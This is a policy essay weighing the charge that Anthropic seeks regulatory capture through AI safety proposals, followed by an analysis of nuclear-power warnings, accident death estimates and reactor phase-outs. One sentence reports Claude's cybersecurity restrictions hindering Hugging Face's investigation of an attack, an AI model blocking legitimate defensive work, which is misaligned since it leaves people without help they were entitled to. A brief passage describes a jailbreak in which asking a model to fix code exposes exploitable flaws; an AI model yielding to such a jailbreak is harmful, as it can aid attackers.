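In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." A compulsory license or an expensive standard keeps newcomers out, so established firms can charge more. These firms lobby for such rules because each gains a lot, while most customers lose too little to lobby against them. Dickinson (2026) quotes Stigler in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects large technology companies to shape AI statutes in the same way. He would rather leave harms from AI to courts and to general laws on fraud and injury.

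Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, made money from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in such start-ups.

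The theory says nothing about whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. Anthropic could be a bootlegger and its warnings could still be true.

### Sacks's criticisms

On the All-In podcast in May 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence because it had an agenda. This account comes from Freedom Bunker, a site sympathetic to him.

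Sacks was still Trump's AI adviser in October, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature," according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark found the attack perplexing and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks greatly exaggerated Anthropic's role. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year, and SB 53, which Anthropic had just helped pass, exempts start-ups from its heaviest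 duties.

Sacks gave up the White House post in spring 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory panel. In August he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind the proposal, and called it a "DMV for AI," a reference to the offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. He predicted that models would have to queue for tests and that China would win.

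The length of the wait would depend on the law. Drug approvals take years, but according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, an executive order Trump signed in June gave the government up to 30 days with certain models before wider release, on a voluntary basis. Congress could set a similar deadline for compulsory tests.

In his September 13 reply to Amodei and Altman, Sacks argued that their companies could slow down without permission because they had a "duopoly" at the frontier. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules first would look like "blackmail" (Townhall (2026)). This argument is hard to reconcile with his August claim that tests would let China win, since a voluntary delay by the two leading American companies could do the same.

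### The leaked bill and Amodei's November plan

Anthropic's proposals changed considerably during 2026. In June, the company published a framework for federal legislation. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On November 30, Amodei set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

| | June framework | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's plan, November |
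|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency, after a set procedure |
| Grounds | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a set level without the required safeguards |
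| Outside evaluators | Independent, and possibly licensed | Registered, but not licensed | Government staff or licensed private groups |
| State laws | Preempted only in exchange for a rigorous federal law | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Free to go further in most areas |

Hot Air summarizes the five-part November plan in a hostile column. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would check it for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block its training or use. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

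The fourth part would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, probably with exceptions for safety work. The fifth would have an agency set levels of ability that no model could exceed without specified safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable."

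Some critics found this too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Sacks instead focused on the lobbying, asking whether Amodei knew what "his own lobbyists have been pushing for" and contrasting Amodei's "high-minded words" with his operatives' "mercenary deeds."

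### How Anthropic could profit from regulation

The simplest way for rules to favor large developers is through fixed costs. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost $20 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 4 percent. Liability works differently, because a company with few customers usually causes less harm and pays less. The radio host Erick Erickson makes this argument in a Townhall column that he says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote almost entirely.

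The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that pacing would save money for companies that already lead. They spend enormous sums on training because they fear a rival will overtake them. If all of them agreed to slow down, each could spend less without losing its place, much as members of a cartel agree to produce less. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements, and Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. A waiver for sharing test results would do little harm to customers, but one that let companies agree on when to release models could do a lot of harm. The November plan reduces this problem by having an agency set the limits, though the companies would lobby it.

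The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic. The contract seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own June framework, which suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and sometimes assigning them at random.

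In October, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This is some evidence that METR is independent, but one review can't settle the question, and government funding for evaluators would be a better safeguard than trusting either side's account of them.

Anthropic may benefit most from rules on open-weight models, because requiring safeguards would restrict Meta more than Anthropic. Erickson says open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and would catch up unless Washington prevented it. Open models can also be useful for defense. When Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity questions hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, the company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

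All this gives Anthropic a plausible motive. But as thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, exempting open-weight models would leave the public exposed to any dangerous ones. American rules would not stop Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models, so Anthropic might lose customers to cheap Chinese models while it waited for permission to train.

### Which companies the rules would cover

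If Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, it should have asked for a disclosure law that covered small companies. Its 2025 proposal instead suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic Proposes New Transparency Framework for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic raised the revenue threshold in its June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026).

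| Law or proposal | Which developers have the main duties | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| SB 53 | Those above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Endorsed it |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Those above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Wrote it |

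Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed, also applies only to the largest developers. An industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it anyway, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

Sacks's best evidence for his charge is the draft bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post on October 17, he said some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later wrote that today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold, and that even California set its line at 10^26. A start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model large enough to be covered, he said, "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime," as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의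 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

He is right that 10^25 is far below the frontier. But the June framework covers only developers that meet both the computation test and one of the money tests, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates that framework into legislative language. With both tests in place, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. So the lower computation threshold would mostly add rich companies whose models are smaller than the largest. There is a case for including them, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

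*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, partly because computation thresholds go out of date quickly. Ball had opposed SB 1047, so the idea of regulating companies by size did not come only from people who wanted more regulation.

Even with a high threshold, however, large companies could form a cartel that restrains competition among themselves and leaves small firms alone. The American Conservative notes that during the Depression, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed trade associations that would keep prices up and exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees. Thresholds are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to destroy start-ups, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it wants protection from Google or Meta.

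### Would Anthropic lose by slowing down?

The rules would bind Anthropic too, and the proposed speed limit might hurt the leading companies most, because it would delay their use of the most capable models while others caught up. Anthropic can slow down voluntarily, as Sacks told it to, but a company that does so alone may be overtaken by a less careful one.

That risk was real by November. OhmyNews describes assessments in which Google's new Gemini 4 outperformed Claude and ChatGPT in coding and several other areas. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model on one index. Two American companies could not have stopped progress at the frontier by themselves. OhmyNews concludes that Amodei called for a slowdown because a rival was catching up. But he had recommended compulsory testing and audits to the Senate in 2023,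 when Anthropic was a much smaller company, so competition from Gemini can't explain why he wants regulation.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model, but the delay is too short and hard to verify to show much about the company's motives. It postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check the original schedule. It concedes that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were also due to buy them that day.

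In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed choices by Anthropic that troubled him, including $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that its risks were under control. According to thezvi, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices that included holding back the Mythos model from February to June, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and supporting export controls. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them is poor evidence of sacrifice. Keeping a finished model off the market for four months is better evidence, since Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by doing so.

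People who don't sell AI models have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and he and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047. In Yandle's terms they are Baptists, who sincerely believe in the rules they support. Their warnings show that Anthropic did not invent the fear, though it could still be exploiting it.

### Anthropic's disputes with the government

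Anthropic has been on worse terms with the federal government than would normally be expected of a company that had captured its regulators. By October 2025, it had refused requests from federal law enforcement to use its models for purposes that included domestic surveillance, according to Quartz. In February 2026, the administration banned it from the Pentagon (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The company had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by trying to label it a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

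In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. It had no specific legal authority to insist, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government. On June 12, the White House used export controls to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day.

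The government's stated reason for the June ban was a jailbreak reported by Amazon. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that this one involved asking Fable to fix a piece of code, which could reveal a flaw that an attacker might exploit, and that older models easily found the same flaws. Officials complained that Amodei argued with them instead of taking the problem seriously.

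Neither dispute was clearly a punishment for supporting regulation, although Sacks's attacks probably strained relations. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on what customers may do with its models. Those limits have little to do with testing frontier models or reporting incidents. In June, the government was more cautious than Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling. Anthropic's warnings may have hurt it in that dispute. It had called Mythos too dangerous for public release in April, which made it harder to persuade officials in June that they were overreacting.

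### Protection from the government

These disputes help to explain the leaked bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would first have had to persuade a federal court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit such powers if they expected a president to abuse them.

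Safety advocates were angrier. Calvin argued that the bill would make it harder to get a court to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it appeared to stop states from seeking such orders and required the federal government to meet too high a standard. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the companies they evaluated. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill read like business interests winning out over safety.

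According to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino defended the need for "a meaningful standard" in court. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, and said it left export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic admitted its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

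The draft is good evidence that Anthropic puts its own interests into legislation, but it mainly protects the company's freedom from the government. Sacks had warned of the opposite, an overbearing regulator that only large companies could satisfy. Researchers have worried about weak rules for longer. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), when there was less AI legislation to study. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use evaluations and other safety practices to steer governments toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Self-certified evaluators paid by developers would fit that description well.

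The behavior of other large companies also counts against Sacks's version. If frontier rules mainly protected established developers, most of those developers should have wanted them, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future. A defender of the charge could reply that Anthropic already does much of what the rules require, so they would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. That is plausible for safety plans and risk reports, but less so for a power to block training, which could stop Anthropic's next model as easily as anyone else's.

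Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists' requests therefore matter at least as much as Amodei's writing. Cimino said in October that some of the pacing ideas were too new to put into a bill. Readers can compare the next draft with the November plan line by line, starting with who may stop a model and whether evaluators need a license.

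## Warnings about nuclear power and how they were later judged

Opponents of AI safety rules say that fear produced bad laws on nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power," and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He fears the same for AI, and calls deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented "a form of murder."

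Anthropic's Jack Clark draws the opposite lesson. During his 2025 dispute with David Sacks, he argued for simple disclosure rules to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that the nuclear industry faced, according to The Decoder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar case that year, noting that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island ended their optimism (CNAS 2025). On this view, people who want AI to succeed should be the most concerned with preventing its first disaster.

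### Early accident studies and the protests of the 1970s

The first official warning about nuclear power came from the government that was promoting it. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that a worst-case reactor accident near a large city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts' estimates of the yearly chance of such an accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor, which shows how uncertain they were. Congress responded that year by capping the industry's liability. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors raised the possible death toll to 45,000, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973.

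A more careful study in 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review panel found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

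Reactors worldwide have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. Five large reactors have suffered major meltdowns, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation. This rate is only roughly comparable with the estimate by Rasmussen's team, because the team studied only two American designs and the three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause. Still, the critics who called the official figures too optimistic were probably right.

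The critics made their own errors, mostly about how many people would die. In 1970 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a government laboratory, warned that radiation would cause 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year if every American received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed. The National Academy of Sciences later put the figure lower, at 3,000 to 15,000. The public's dose from reactors also never came close to the allowed amount, partly because the controversy helped persuade regulators to tighten the limits on emissions.

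Opposition to nuclear power grew into a mass movement in the 1970s. Protesters occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in West Germany in 1975, and police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, two years later. The protesters feared accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In March 1979, a stuck valve and mistakes by confused operators caused half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, to melt. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material. People living nearby received about one millirem on average, less than a chest X-ray, and a presidential commission expected either no extra cancers or too few to detect. Most later studies agreed, although one reanalysis linked the radioactive plume to lung cancer and leukemia. Protesters had correctly warned that a meltdown could happen, but containment protected the public as engineers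 had said it would.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, had no such containment. Two workers died that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within months. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, found a large increase in thyroid cancer among people exposed as children, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk. It counted about 19,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 and attributed roughly a quarter to radiation. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and UNSCEAR knew of 15 deaths from it by 2005. The committee found signs of extra leukemia among cleanup workers but no convincing evidence of other radiation-related cancers in the general population.

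A tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima in March 2011. UNSCEAR has found no health damage among residents that it can attribute to radiation. Doctors found many thyroid cancers in local children, which UNSCEAR attributes mainly to sensitive screening. The World Health Organization predicted in 2013 that cancer rates would not rise measurably outside the most contaminated places. Japan's government has accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as related to radiation.

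Forecasts of the eventual toll look very different from these findings.

| Forecast | People included | Predicted toll |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2006 (Chernobyl) | Cleanup workers and residents of contaminated areas in three countries | Up to 9,000 cancer deaths |
| Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, 2006 (Chernobyl) | Europe, to 2065 | About 16,000 cancer deaths |
| Greenpeace, 2006 (Chernobyl) | Mainly the former Soviet Union and Europe | About 93,000 cancer deaths |
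| John Gofman, 1986 (Chernobyl) | World | About 500,000 cancer deaths |
| Alexey Yablokov and colleagues, 2009 (Chernobyl) | World, to 2004 | 985,000 deaths from all causes |
| John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, 2012 (Fukushima) | World | About 130 cancer deaths |
| Christopher Busby, 2011 (Fukushima) | Within 200 kilometers, over 50 years | More than 400,000 cancers |

### Why the Chernobyl estimates differ so much

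Most of these forecasts use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every unit of radiation adds the same cancer risk, however small the dose. Doses are measured in sieverts, and a common estimate is that one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Most people receive two or three thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources.

The evidence is good at high doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about a tenth of a sievert. Below that, cancers from other causes hide the effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, notes that about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers. If a million people each received a hundredth of a sievert, the model would predict 500 extra deaths on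 top of about 200,000. Chance alone could shift the total by several hundred, and a slight difference in smoking would shift it more.

A tiny risk to each person can add up to many deaths in a large population. If 500 million Europeans each received half a millisievert from Chernobyl, the model predicts 12,500 deaths, although each person's added risk would be one in 40,000. Much of the gap between the WHO's estimate and that of Cardis and colleagues therefore comes from the different populations they cover. Gofman also assumed a higher risk per unit of dose. Yablokov's group used a weaker method, attributing differences in overall death rates to radiation at a time when poverty and alcohol were killing many people in the region.

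UNSCEAR refused to forecast deaths at very low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. A prediction of 16,000 deaths in Europe may be correct, but no study of cancer records will ever confirm it. A prediction of half a million is much harder to defend, since it requires either a far higher risk per dose or far more exposure than the evidence supports. Busby's forecast for Fukushima has the same problem.

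### What Germany and Japan lost by closing reactors

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and closed the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how much each power plant would have generated with and without the phase-out, using a machine learning model trained on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and plant output.

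Between 2011 and 2017, the closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2, gas 8.3, and lignite, a dirtier coal, most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the value they placed on those deaths.

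The death toll is uncertain. Using readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, and counting only people within 20 kilometers of a plant, lowered the estimated cost of the deaths to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a lower total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile.

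A rough calculation supports that conclusion. The working paper cites estimates of $330 billion to $750 billion for the cost of the Fukushima accident. If the phase-out cost $12.4 billion a year before subtracting the savings on accidents and waste, it would break even by preventing one accident of that size every 27 to 60 years. The phase-out involved eight to ten reactors, so that means one accident per 200 to 600 years of reactor operation, or about one per 800 to 2,200 years at the published study's lowest cost. The world has had two accidents on this scale in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation, so the closures look like a mistake at either cost, though by a much smaller margin at the lower one.

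Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the country's nuclear phase-out. He suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident more easily than they can connect a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

In Japan, the harm came through higher electricity prices. The country shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and replaced them mainly with imported fossil fuels. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions that had depended on reactors to very different degrees. Prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 15 percent in Chugoku, which had little nuclear power. Using monthly data from 21 cities, they estimated how much less electricity households bought when prices rose, then tested whether cold weather killed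 more people when electricity was expensive.

A 10 percent increase in the price of electricity reduced household use by about 3 percent, and deaths during freezing weather rose with the price, mainly from heart and circulatory disease. Neidell and colleagues attributed at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to higher prices in the cities they studied. Those cities held 28 percent of Japan's population, so they estimated more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. By comparison, Ten Hoeve and Jacobson had projected 130 deaths from radiation.

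The national figure of 4,500 deaths assumes that people in small towns respond to prices and cold as people in large cities do. A bigger problem is that comparing it with 130 deaths does not settle whether the shutdown was wrong. Closing the other reactors after the Fukushima accident could only prevent another one, perhaps closer to Tokyo, while engineers checked the reactors' earthquake defenses. The relevant comparison is between the 4,500 deaths and the harm the shutdown could be expected to prevent. That harm was probably far smaller over four years, but the study did not estimate it.

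Fear also caused deaths more directly, through the evacuation around Fukushima. A research brief on Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* puts these deaths at 1,232. Many of the dead were elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Some evacuation was sensible, since nobody knew at first how much radiation would escape, but officials could have moved frail patients more slowly and with better care.

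### If coal replaced 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear power

About 13 large reactors produce a hundred terawatt-hours in a year. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, compared with 0.07 for nuclear power. Their nuclear figure covers routine operation and ordinary accidents, so the table adds Chernobyl separately by dividing its predicted deaths by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have generated worldwide.

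| Source of 100 terawatt-hours | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Coal | 2,460 |
| The mix that replaced German reactors (1,100 deaths per 53.2 terawatt-hours) | 2,070 |
| Nuclear, without Chernobyl | 7 |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 Chernobyl deaths | 23 |
| Nuclear, with 93,000 Chernobyl deaths | 100 |

Replacing the reactors with coal would therefore kill more than 2,000 people a year. The estimate for coal could be off by a factor of four in either direction, but even the low end of 600 deaths a year would exceed the nuclear figure based on Greenpeace's forecast. The result depends heavily on what replaces the reactors. Wind and solar power kill very few people, so a country that could build enough of them to replace its reactors would save few lives by keeping the reactors open. Germany was building wind and solar farms anyway, and if it had kept its reactors running, those farms could have replaced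 coal plants instead.

These studies support the objection that the crude form of the precautionary principle ignores the harm that restrictions do. A more careful version would also treat coal smoke as a threat, and might well have led to more reactors.

### Did regulation stop nuclear power?

Andreessen says that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The United States has fewer than 100 reactors today. The precautionary principle is a poor explanation for this shortfall, since it is usually traced to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, before Three Mile Island and before the principle had much influence on American law. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made plants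 that took a decade to build very expensive.

Regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes to plants already under construction, and the resulting delays added interest costs. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never sold power commercially because local and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

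Studies of construction costs also find other causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and worker productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly. Critics questioned the Korean figures because they came from the industry, but if they are roughly right, a country can regulate reactors and still build them cheaply.

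The economist John Quiggin (2023) has a different objection. He thinks a techno-optimist should be celebrating solar power, because the world now adds about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because panels run at full power for far fewer hours than reactors. Solar power was also too expensive to replace coal in 1980, so his objection is a stronger argument against regretting the lost reactors today than against regretting them then.

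Regulation also partly explains the low death rate in the table. Chernobyl shows what could happen without a proper containment building. In 2008, engineers at Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the plant, but the company did not build defenses against one. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company and its regulators. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, stood on higher ground and shut down safely. So a good safety record doesn't show that the rules behind it were unnecessary, or that every rule was worth its cost.

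### The Trump administration's changes to radiation rules

For 50 years, American rules have required companies to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable," a standard known as ALARA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model behind it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions against the linear model in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). It kept the model again in July 2026 because the evidence did not support declaring any dose completely safe, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But it proposed to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The annual limits would generally stay at 5 rem (0.05 sieverts) for workers and 0.1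 rem for the public, with stronger precautions required as workers' doses approached their limit. Some workers could exceed the annual limit under special conditions.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must stay under 55 miles per hour and also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the industry's safety, answered in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that without ALARA companies would lose their incentive to maintain protective practices. Both have a point. The NRC found that many companies spend far more to avoid a given dose than its own guidelines recommend, so they apparently don't know when they may stop reducing doses. But Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public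 health?* that people near plants could receive higher doses if the rule is dropped. Under the linear model, someone who received the public limit every year for 70 years would add about 0.35 percentage points to a roughly 20 percent chance of dying of cancer.

The NRC expects its whole proposal to save the industry only $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to power plants, they would save about one cent per megawatt-hour, on electricity that sells for tens of dollars. The estimate may miss some savings for new designs, which Nieh expects to benefit most, but radiation rules are evidently not the reason existing plants are expensive.

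Nieh gave AI's demand for electricity as one reason for the changes. Safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute question whether that demand can justify fast-tracking reactors. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). In November, the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety committee, a change that will take effect in February 2027 unless it draws serious objections (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The agency is also losing staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). Simplifying an unclear standard is harder to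 defend when the NRC is also weakening the groups that would notice a mistake.

### Nuclear weapons and the argument from survival

In December 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued and more countries joined it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people often cite his forecast as a false alarm.

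Snow's conditions held only in part. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and a 1968 treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Warnings like Snow's may have helped to bring about these agreements, but "certainty" was still too strong a word.

Survival is much weaker evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would be 0.99^77, or about 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still be almost 10 percent. The peaceful record rules out a constant danger as high as Snow's, but it is poor evidence for distinguishing between a very small annual risk and one that most people would find intolerable. Survival is also weak evidence because nobody would be here to examine the record if a war had killed everyone.

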